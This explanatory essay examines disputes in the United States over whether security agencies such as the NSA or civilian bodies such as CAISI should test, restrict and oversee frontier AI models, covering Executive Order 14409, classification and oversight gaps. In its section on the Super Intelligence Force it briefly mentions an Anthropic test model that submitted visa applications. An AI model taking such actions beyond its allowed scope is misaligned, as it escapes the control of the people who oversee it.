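# Who controls advanced AI: disputes between national security agencies and civilian oversight bodies

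## The agencies, the overseers and what they disagree about

Governments have begun to claim authority over the most capable AI models, and their institutions disagree about which should exercise it. Some of these institutions are security agencies, whose main task is defence, intelligence or the protection of secret systems, such as the Pentagon or the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Others are civilian oversight bodies, which sit outside the security agencies and test, authorise, review or correct decisions, such as standards institutes, regulators, legislatures, courts, auditors and data protection authorities. The dispute is most prominent in the United States, where it became public in 2026.

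One example illustrates most of the disagreement. A developer has trained a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best that exist at the time) that can find and exploit flaws in software. A hospital could use it to repair its network, and a criminal could use it to break in. Someone must decide who tests the model, who may hold it back, who may use it, and who checks the decision afterwards. A government might step in at any of these four points. Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, faced roughly this situation in April 2026 with a model called Mythos. The company itself chose to give the model to selected partners first, so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

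### Who can order what in Washington

Few American government bodies can order an AI developer to do anything. Most can order only other parts of the government, and several cannot order anyone to change what they are doing. In the table, CAISI is the Commerce Department's civilian AI testing centre, which was first called the AI Safety Institute and had been renamed CAISSI by November 2026.

| Body | What it can order | To whom it answers |
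|---|---|---|
| NSA | Emergency measures on military, intelligence and classified government systems | The Secretary of Defense and, for intelligence work, the Director of National Intelligence |
| Pentagon (Department of Defense, also styled Department of War) | How the armed forces use AI, and the terms on which they buy it | The President |
| Director of National Intelligence | Common policy and priorities for the intelligence agencies | The President |
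| National Cyber Director | Nothing to developers; advises and coordinates cyber policy | The President |
| Commerce Department | Export restrictions, including restrictions on AI models | The President |
| CAISI | Nothing; tests models by agreement with developers | The Commerce Department, through its standards institute, NIST |
| CISA, the civilian cyber agency | Binding security directives to civilian federal agencies | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
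| Congressional committees | Testimony and documents, by subpoena if necessary | Their chamber of Congress and the voters |
| Inspectors general | Access to their own agency's records; otherwise they recommend | The agency's head and Congress |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Access to agency records for audits; otherwise it recommends | Congress |
| Courts | A halt to unlawful government action, once somebody sues | Higher courts |

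Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the NSA director has a limited emergency power to tell an agency to take "any lawful action" to protect a national security system, which is roughly a computer system for military, intelligence or classified work. The director issues the order to the head of the agency that owns the system. It covers a company's computers only if the company runs them on an agency's behalf, so it does not apply to a developer that sells a model to the public.

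A committee sets the standing rules for these systems. President Donald Trump re-established it in the same memorandum, with a chair from the National Security Council staff. The Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence, the NSA and the White House budget office have seats on it. The Commerce Department, CISA and the National Cyber Director may only recommend advisers.

Britain divides the work along similar lines. Its AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tests models with a budget about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according to figures in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, protects secret systems, and a judicial commissioner and a parliamentary committee oversee the intelligence services. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose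 models. The Commission can demand information from them and fine them, powers that no American civilian testing body has. Member states remain responsible for national security. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue between governments, but neither can give orders to a state or a company.

### Testing and release

Pre-release testing is government evaluation of a model before its developer offers it to customers. For the model that exploits software flaws, testers might have it attack programs with known weaknesses and measure how often it breaks in and how much help it needs. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of this kind under voluntary agreements, and its remit also covers biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026),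 there is a separate, classified benchmark, and the NSA director decides which models pass its threshold and count as "covered frontier models".

The dispute over testing is mostly about which of these arrangements should lead, the one with access to secret knowledge of cyber warfare or the one that can work in the open. Both are weak because developers can decline to take part. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, warned of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, and said that narrow criteria or a short review could also let risks through.

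A bad test result does not stop a release either. Trump stated in the June order that it authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. To stop a release, the government needs the developer's consent or a power that Congress created for another purpose. The most important such power is export control, which lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. On 12 June 2026 the department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, which led to what *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes as a nineteen-day shutdown. Holding a model back can mean a ban, a few weeks' delay, or access for only a small group of customers. An official who would never get agreement to a ban might easily get agreement to a delay.

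### Use, and the three stages of oversight

The armed forces already have access to commercial AI. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A statute, a Pentagon directive, a contract or a company's terms of use can limit what soldiers and analysts do with those systems. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump made commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use and told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off a system on which a mission depends. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how far a company may set its own limits.

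Oversight of any such use can come at three stages. Authorisation comes beforehand, as when a court grants a warrant or an official approves a weapon before troops receive it. Supervision takes place during use, when somebody watches what the system does and can correct or stop it. Review comes afterwards, when an auditor, a committee or a judge examines what happened.

Each stage of oversight has a weakness. A body that authorises can prevent harm, but it has to predict that harm, and its approval may mean little once the developer replaces the approved version of a model. A reviewer has records to work from but is too late to protect anyone already hurt. Supervision would avoid both problems if the supervisor were independent, but during a military operation the supervisor is normally part of the chain of command.

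### Review and secrecy

Most American reviewers cannot order an agency to change what it does. Inspectors general are part of the agencies they examine and report both to agency leaders and to Congress, as the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) explains. They make findings and recommendations but usually rely on others to enforce them. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch* describes a case in which the Commerce Department threatened to withhold records from its inspector general, and Congress used the funding of the department's general counsel to make it hand them over. The GAO, which audits for Congress, also depends on this kind of congressional backing.

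Courts can do more, because a judge can block an unlawful decision, but only after someone harmed by the decision sues. The Supreme Court has also held that the President's own actions are not directly reviewable under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how agencies must act. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that plaintiffs therefore sue the agencies and officials who carry out a presidential order.

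Leading AI companies promised in a voluntary accord of September 2026 to hire outside auditors and set up an independent committee. They want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the White House account in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

What any reviewer can do depends on what the reviewer can see. Classification is the system by which the US government restricts access to information on national security grounds. It rests largely on the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed and which eCFR's *Classified National Security Information* (2010) still listed in July 2026 as the authority for the federal rules. An official with the power to classify may mark information at one of three levels:

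- Confidential, if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security
- Secret, if the damage would be serious
- Top Secret, if the damage would be exceptionally grave

The information must also fall into a listed category, such as cryptology or infrastructure vulnerabilities, and must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. A private developer's model therefore does not become classified under this order merely because it is dangerous, but the results of the NSA's tests on it can be classified.

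Obama also forbade officials to classify information to hide violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Compliance is hard to check because overseers need access to information before they can judge whether it should be classified, and the executive branch controls much of that access. Even Congress handles classified material partly under informal agreements between legislators and executive officials, alongside its own rules and customs (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

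### Statutes, orders and memoranda

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the President signs, or that Congress passes over his veto. An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually to officials of the executive branch. It has legal force only if it draws on the President's constitutional powers or on power Congress has delegated to him. An order can therefore bind a private developer only if one of those sources gives the President authority over that developer.

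A presidential memorandum can have the same legal force as an executive order; the main difference is publication. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), executive orders with general legal effect must appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, while many national security directives stay secret until years or decades after the President who issued them has left office. Trump's NSPM-11 is public but provides for a classified annex.

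Presidents can write orders and memoranda quickly, and their successors can revoke them just as quickly. In NSPM-12, Trump rescinded directives from 1990 and 2022. On 20 January 2025, he revoked Biden's main order on AI, issued in October 2023. Congress can pass a bill to override an order that rests on delegated power, or to deny it funding, but the President can veto that bill.

Statutes are harder to change than executive orders. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which is presumably where CAISI's latest name comes from. The order changed no statute, because only Congress can alter a statutory definition, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out. An arrangement for overseeing AI that rests on an executive order therefore lasts only as long as Presidents want it to, whoever leads it.

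### Four kinds of bypass

Officials can avoid a rule's requirements without breaking it. The following invented examples concern a hypothetical law that bars every ministry from running an AI model on its network until a testing centre has approved it.

A ministry plainly breaks the rule if it installs the model without approval. A more careful ministry can avoid the rule by using another power, such as an emergency purchasing law. Instead of installing the model on its own network, it pays a contractor to run the model on the contractor's computers, where the approval requirement does not apply. If a ministry does install the model without approval and a newspaper finds out, the government can add an exemption to the rule that takes effect from the day before the installation. The government can also disable the body that enforces the rule by dismissing the centre's examiners and appointing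 no successors, which leaves nobody to refuse approval or to notice that it is missing.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A court can deal with a broken rule if someone brings the case. The contractor arrangement may be lawful at every step, in which case the rule itself is at fault and only the legislature can fix it. Retroactive changes call for a limit on the power to amend, and an overseer that has been disabled needs a protected budget and protection against dismissal. A government that openly changes a rule for future cases is using its authority in the normal way, not bypassing the rule. An empty post is not necessarily a bypass either, since it may be the result of neglect.

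### Where civilian and security authority overlap

The roles of security agencies and civilian bodies overlap. The Commerce Department is civilian but can use export controls on national security grounds. CAISI looks for national security risks and leads a testing taskforce that includes the Pentagon, the NSA and civilian departments. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon jointly run GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities described in Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

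Elected civilians also command the armed forces. The President is commander-in-chief, a civilian secretary runs the Pentagon, and the executive agencies in the table all ultimately work for the President. In October 2026 Trump chose the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force on AI policy, as Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. A month later two unnamed former officials told Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

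"Civilian" can therefore mean out of uniform, outside the security agencies, or independent of the President, and people who call for civilian control do not always say which they want. A Commerce Secretary who stops a model on security grounds is civilian in the first two senses but not the third, because the President can dismiss him as easily as he can dismiss the Secretary of Defense.

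## The case for putting security agencies in charge

If the Commerce Secretary and the NSA director both answer to the President, the choice between them depends on what each knows and how quickly each can act. Officials who want a larger role for the security agencies think those agencies know more and can act faster. In spring 2026 the office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large AI evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of frontier models to digital nuclear weapons, as Rioja24's *La inteligencia artificial, un nuevo desafío para la seguridad global* reported. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official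 says* (2026).

The case for putting security agencies in charge rests on five premises, about secret systems, secret tests, expertise, speed and the President's responsibility. Some of these premises justify only letting the NSA test a model, not letting it decide what happens to the model.

### What secret knowledge adds

A standards institute can measure how well a model breaks into ordinary software, but it cannot test the model on a classified network. In Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (June 2026), an unnamed US official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems and that the model had identified vulnerabilities within hours. Senator Mark Warner made a stronger claim, which he attributed to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA: "This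 tool broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official cautioned that finding a flaw within hours is not the same as exploiting it within hours, and the NSA declined to comment. Even the official's weaker account supports the first premise of the case for putting security agencies in charge, that some of the most serious capabilities involve systems that only those agencies can open to testers.

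The same skills also threaten hospitals and banks, though, and people can see that without classified information. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government in a letter that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good at these tasks". Supporters of putting security agencies in charge can fairly reply that classified networks are in more danger if many models have these skills. But the trial took place under Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic set up, so the agencies learned what they needed to know without controlling the model's release.

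If the government published the tasks it uses to test AI models, a hostile intelligence service could see which methods of attack the testers look for and, by elimination, which they would miss. Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy for a different reason. He thinks the tests cannot certify a model as safe, but are useful because they give the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private.

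Hickok objects to how far the secrecy extends. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role, and she expects that many security professionals at companies running critical infrastructure will never learn the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Agencies could keep the tests secret and still publish the results. Defenders of secrecy can point out that a high score would show a foreign intelligence service which model is most worth stealing. That is a good reason to withhold detailed scores but a weak one to withhold, say, an annual count of the models tested. It also does little to explain why the White House kept the framework itself unpublished, or why CAISI would have had to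 stop publishing its findings, as reports cited in the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) claimed.

The third premise is that the people who read the results should be able to compare them with classified information. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a common make of router. A civilian tester can say that the flaw is serious, but an NSA analyst may also know that a foreign service is already using it, or that an American military network depends on the same router. The analyst needs a security clearance and access to the particular files to make that comparison.

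Civilians can also hold clearances, and the testing taskforce that CAISI leads already includes the NSA. The usual reply is that a clearance does not give access to every file, and that intelligence officers share more readily with their own colleagues than with the Commerce Department. This is probably true, but a President could order the agencies to share more. Trump himself did not apply the argument from expertise consistently. He put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, where, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the offices with much of the government's technical expertise in cyber policy had only consulting roles.

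### Speed and the President's responsibility

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued at a hackers' conference in August 2026 that regulation would be too slow. He said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process of being created. He asked instead for a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which companies and the government exchange information and respond quickly, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). A classified benchmark fits that description. When a new kind of attack appears, the NSA can add it to the tests without announcing a rule and waiting for public comment.

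But this is an argument for discretion, which a civilian body could also have. Congress could give CAISI a permanent mandate and let it change the tests as often as it liked. The security-led route was not especially quick either. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary was privately alarmed at the slow pace of AI policy, and that the drafting exposed tension between him and Cairncross. Kosiba's remarks in late August, almost three months after Trump signed the order, did not establish that the testing programme was fully operational. Cairncross could fairly respond that Congress had been slower, since in July the Congressional Research Service could point only to proposed legislation and a discussion draft on testing models before release.

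The last premise is that security agencies are more democratically accountable than AI companies. A company director who releases a dangerous model answers to shareholders, whereas the officials who run the agencies answer to a President whom voters can remove. The White House relies on the same chain of command in NSPM-11, which places responsibility on one elected person whom the public can identify.

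However, voters can punish only what they find out about, and the President is equally responsible for the Commerce Department. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also argues that the Trump administration's gutting of agencies, contradictory impulses on regulation and openness to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI. Defenders can answer that members of Congress do receive secret information on the public's behalf. By Warner's account, for example, a senator had learned of the Mythos trial from the head of the NSA. But the public got only one sentence about it, at a banking committee hearing. An anonymous official then qualified that statement, and nobody outside the government could tell which version was right.

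### The argument inside the administration

None of these premises is a reason for the NSA to have the final word rather than brief whoever does. Officials fought over this in May 2026. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* that the administration was "sharply split" over a bigger role for the intelligence agencies, and that one person called the struggle between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight".

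Commerce had a head start, as CAISI had announced agreements on 5 May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. Days later the announcement disappeared from NIST's website. According to a person familiar with the matter in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), CAISI was told to remove it while the White House worked out its order. The Next Web reported that Commerce officials warned that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if the intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see safety testing as a weapon. The first warning remains hard to judge because Kosiba described many conversations with the frontier companies but would not say whether any of them had given the NSA an unreleased model.

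A third group, close to the industry, feared delay more than it feared either agency. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that the version he rejected had given the government 90 days with a model. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and by then an outside adviser, secured a 30-day window and a voluntary arrangement, while others pressed for a mandatory one. He and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for the clause against licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) attributes these details to unnamed sources, but Sacks publicly called the shorter window "a game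 changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

Accounts of the abandoned draft conflict. The Next Web reported that it would have given CAISI a formal mandate. Yet Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May, and the signed text does not mention CAISI. Perhaps more than one draft circulated. In either case, the NSA director gained the power to decide which models count, while the industry's allies got most of the limits they wanted on what follows from that decision. The order does not include the centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

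### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 divides the work on new models as follows. The three departments in the first row had 60 days, until 1 August, to finish their work.

| Task | Who does it | Who is only consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark and design the voluntary framework | Treasury; the Pentagon, through the NSA director; Homeland Security, through the CISA director | The White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director; the President's science and technology assistant; Commerce, through the director of NIST |
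| Determine what counts as a "covered frontier model" | The NSA director | The National Cyber Director; the science and technology assistant; the CISA director; other Pentagon representatives |
| Choose the partners who get early access | The developer and the federal government together | Nobody named |

The Commerce Department is consulted on building the benchmark and the Treasury helps build it, but neither has a role in the determination.

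The determination matters because the rest of the section applies only to covered models. The section's wording leaves some doubt about how much the director decides. Read literally, "such a determination" refers to the threshold itself, so he would set it. Most press accounts take the phrase to mean that he decides which models meet the threshold. He may well do both, and although he must consult others, they cannot veto his decision.

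Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected to this step. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. The NSA applies the label using a benchmark that the company cannot see, and Trump's order includes the usual clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court. But the NSA cannot score a model that it cannot run, so a company can avoid the label by keeping an unreleased model to itself, at least until the NSA gets access as a customer or after release. The order also attaches no penalty to the label.

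Once the director decides that a model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from the date these selected companies get the model, which is earlier than the public release date that news reports often use. The government therefore gets the model before the defenders who are supposed to use it to repair their software. The terms of access must cover confidentiality, insider threats, intellectual property and how officials use the model.

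The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Hickok considers this a large power for an intelligence agency to share in, because early access to the strongest models is valuable. The purpose stated in the order is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order does not list criteria for choosing partners or specify what happens if the two sides disagree.

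The last clause disclaims mandatory licensing and preclearance, but it limits only Section 3. Elsewhere in the order, Trump preserved the powers that agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of them, export control, against Anthropic ten days later. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), which supports the order, described it as giving the government an "early look" at powerful models to make it more aware of possible security risks.

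### One model's way through the process

Take the developer from the opening example, and suppose that it plans to give its model to the first partners on 1 May.

In March the company asks the government whether the model is covered. NSA staff run it against the classified benchmark, and it breaks into enough of the targets to pass the threshold. The director consults the other officials and declares it a covered frontier model. The agencies tell the company its score only if they think it appropriate, and engineers without clearances may learn only that the model is covered. Section 3 sets no time limit for this stage, so a slow answer could delay the company by more than the 30 days that Sacks fought for.

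The government's access begins on 1 April. That month, its testers discover that the model can get into a type of remote-access software many hospitals use. The company and the officials agree on a list of partners that includes the software's maker, a bank and an electricity utility. The partners receive the model on 1 May and start repairing their systems. Smaller hospitals may also get help, because the order directs CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to use covered models where appropriate. The company chooses its own date in June to put the model on general sale.

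Suppose that on 28 April the NSA concludes that the model is too dangerous for anyone to have. Under Section 3, the director cannot extend the 30 days or forbid the release. He can try to persuade the company or ask another department to use its own powers. He could have done the same if the company had declined to take part, which is one reason critics say the framework became compulsory in practice.

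Nextgov/FCW reported that in August the White House told developers the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and modify. The process would therefore never have started if the company had planned to publish its model's weights. Yet a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. On the first premise of the security case, such a model should worry the NSA at least as much as a closed one.

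### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own uses for the models it evaluates. One officer is responsible for both kinds of work. According to Rudd's written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), the director of the NSA also commands US Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations, and serves as National Manager, the official who protects national security systems.

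He has used that position to speed up deployment. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, he set up a task force across the NSA and Cyber Command to put commercial models on the most highly classified networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and most of its technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center. Current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Defense One, which relayed that report, added that the NSA had obtained exceptions from Anthropic. The NSA did so even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from defence work.

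The conflict of interest probably does little to distort the score, because an agency that intends to use a model wants to know accurately what it can do. The conflict is more likely to affect the threshold, since a lower one makes more models subject to early access. But the terms are voluntary, so companies could stop offering their models if the NSA labelled everything, which discourages it from setting the threshold too low.

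The flaws that a model finds during testing are a harder problem. In the imagined case, the hospitals need the NSA to tell the maker of the remote-access software at once. But if a hostile government runs the same software, the NSA also has a reason to keep the flaw secret and use it. The vulnerability clearinghouse can coordinate repairs, but the order does not require the NSA to share what it discovers while testing a covered model. Defenders can reply that a flaw in shared software also endangers American networks, and that the NSA, which is responsible for defending some of them, will often want the flaw repaired and so have a motive to disclose it.

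Being a customer could also make the NSA reluctant to restrict a model, because the agency could lose access itself. Parts of it temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute over the export-control directive. The Commerce Department imposed that restriction even though the NSA used the model, which suggests that the NSA's interest as a user does not decide the outcome when another department has the power to restrict models. The risk that this interest would influence the decision would be greater if the same agency evaluated models and decided whether to restrict them.

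Kosiba has promised that humans will "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law. His assurance covers surveillance law and the agency's internal rules, but a lawful evaluation can still favour the evaluator. None of the reporting on the NSA and Mythos describes a skewed evaluation, but classified results would hide one. The objection shows that someone with no operational use for the models should see the results and the list of flaws, not that the NSA should stop testing. The duty to consult CISA and the White House is a weak substitute for that access.

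### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump expanded the intelligence agencies' role in AI policy well beyond testing when he announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Two of the four, Ferguson and Kupor, come from outside the security agencies.

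Clayton is a lawyer who used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he had been Director of National Intelligence for only two months. His appointment rests more on the argument from presidential responsibility than on the argument from expertise. "The risk of not being first is high", he told the Wall Street Journal, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The same fear of falling behind had led to a shorter testing window in May.

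The Super Intelligence Force coordinates and advises. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and its review of how companies report AI incidents is meant to find improvements possible under agencies' existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Only a department or commission with its own legal authority, such as Ferguson's, could issue an order to a company.

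At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that, by the White House's account, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The leaders nevertheless warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael took on building a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and hacks, while Clayton and Cairncross took charge of a working group on the September accord.

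On 12 November Michael reported progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. Task force members also discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical businesses might disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects such exchanges, was due to expire the following month, and only Congress could renew it.

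On 3 December officials from the task force met six companies that had signed the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a White House statement carried by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. A task force under the country's intelligence chief had thus spent much of its first two months on incident reports, auditors and company controls, work that a civilian regulator could do without access to secrets. Its 120 days, counted from the adoption of the charter, end on 12 February 2027.

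## The case for a civilian lead set up by law

Supporters of a civilian lead want Congress to pass a law that makes a body outside the security agencies the government's main evaluator of frontier models and sets its powers and limits. They usually propose CAISI. The NSA could still test models on classified networks, but the civilian body would take over deciding which models deserve the government's attention and would report the test results to developers, Congress and the public.

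Merve Hickok, who heads a research group called the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted Trump to build on CAISI's existing agreements and set a public standard for evaluation. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) offers a more detailed plan that gives each agency a role. OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI, partly out of self-interest.

### What a civilian evaluator could do better

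Executive Order 14409 covers models based only on their cyber capabilities. A model that is mediocre at breaking into networks would fall below the NSA's threshold even if it could guide a beginner through making a toxin, revealed patients' records or rejected loan applicants because of their race. Hickok objects that the order leaves out privacy, civil liberties and public safety. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers and civil rights.

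The order deals with one kind of risk and leaves other agencies free to test for the rest, as CAISI does for biological and chemical weapons. Its defenders can cite this in reply, but someone still has to weigh a model's different dangers together before the government advises its developer. A signals intelligence agency is an odd choice for that job when the dangers include toxins or lending.

Car safety shows the value of publishing test results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. Buyers can compare cars, and engineers can dispute the test methods. Hickok makes a similar comparison with drug approvals and environmental permits, where courts and journalists can eventually examine the record.

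AI probably needs this outside checking more than cars do, because the methods for testing it are immature. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is not yet a standard way to test how safely AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human prompting, behave in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way. If the government keeps such a test secret, few people can point out the defect. But unlike a crash-test report, a detailed account of how a model broke into a router might help a criminal.

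The argument for separating the evaluator from the user starts from their different aims. A user wants a model that will do its job, so it welcomes a high score on hacking, while an evaluator acting for the public treats the same score as a warning of what other people could do with the model. An office with both jobs has reasons to keep a useful flaw secret and to avoid offending a supplier, as the NSA's position illustrates. It might also use its evaluations to put pressure on a supplier that refuses its terms.

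The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic lends some support to this worry. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the Pentagon imposed the supply-chain-risk designation in March 2026 after Anthropic refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. CAISI meanwhile kept its testing agreement with the company. The Atlantic Council treats this as institutional inconsistency, but it is also how separation should work, since a dispute over contract terms did not stop the government from examining Anthropic's models. The dispute still affected CAISI. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days, partly out of dislike of Anthropic, his former employer, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

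Decisions about frontier models can also cost companies and their customers a lot of money. After the export-control directive, Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model from every customer and negotiated privately for its return. The Atlantic Council wants public criteria, a written finding and a route of appeal in such cases. Under its proposal, CAISI would conduct the safety review, CISA would contribute threat data, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict a model only on the basis of a written finding by CAISI. A company could then contest the finding, and a court would have a standard to enforce.

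However, the department that issued the directive was civilian, so putting civilians in charge would not have helped Anthropic. A statutory duty to give reasons might have, and Congress could impose the same duty on the NSA.

### What the developers stand to gain

On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. OpenAI proposed making CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety and having it evaluate the most capable models before release. The evaluation would be compulsory, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

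In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviewed each provision of the blueprint and found several that suit OpenAI. Federal law would displace state laws on frontier safety, including California's, which is already in force. If Congress did this before CAISI had working methods, developers would temporarily face no effective state or federal rules. OpenAI also defines safety narrowly, as protection against catastrophes such as cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. This definition omits privacy, discrimination and fraud, which are a continuing expense for a company that sells products. The companies would also help CAISI develop the methods it would use to test them.

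Anthropic published its own framework eight days later, proposing a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment. This would restrict Anthropic more than OpenAI's plan would restrict OpenAI. But compulsory tests can favour established developers, since start-ups may find the cost harder to bear. Khan compares OpenAI's requirements to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier, and says their effect will depend on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

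None of this refutes the proposals. OpenAI's best argument is that only the government has classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in weapons of mass destruction. Khan rightly replies that this is a reason for the government to evaluate the models itself. Having industry help design the tests is a shortcut for a government that lacks both access to the models and people who know the latest methods.

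### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it evaluate their models. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new mission (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He kept the voluntary agreements and the unclassified evaluations, but also told CAISI to assess the state of international competition in AI and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

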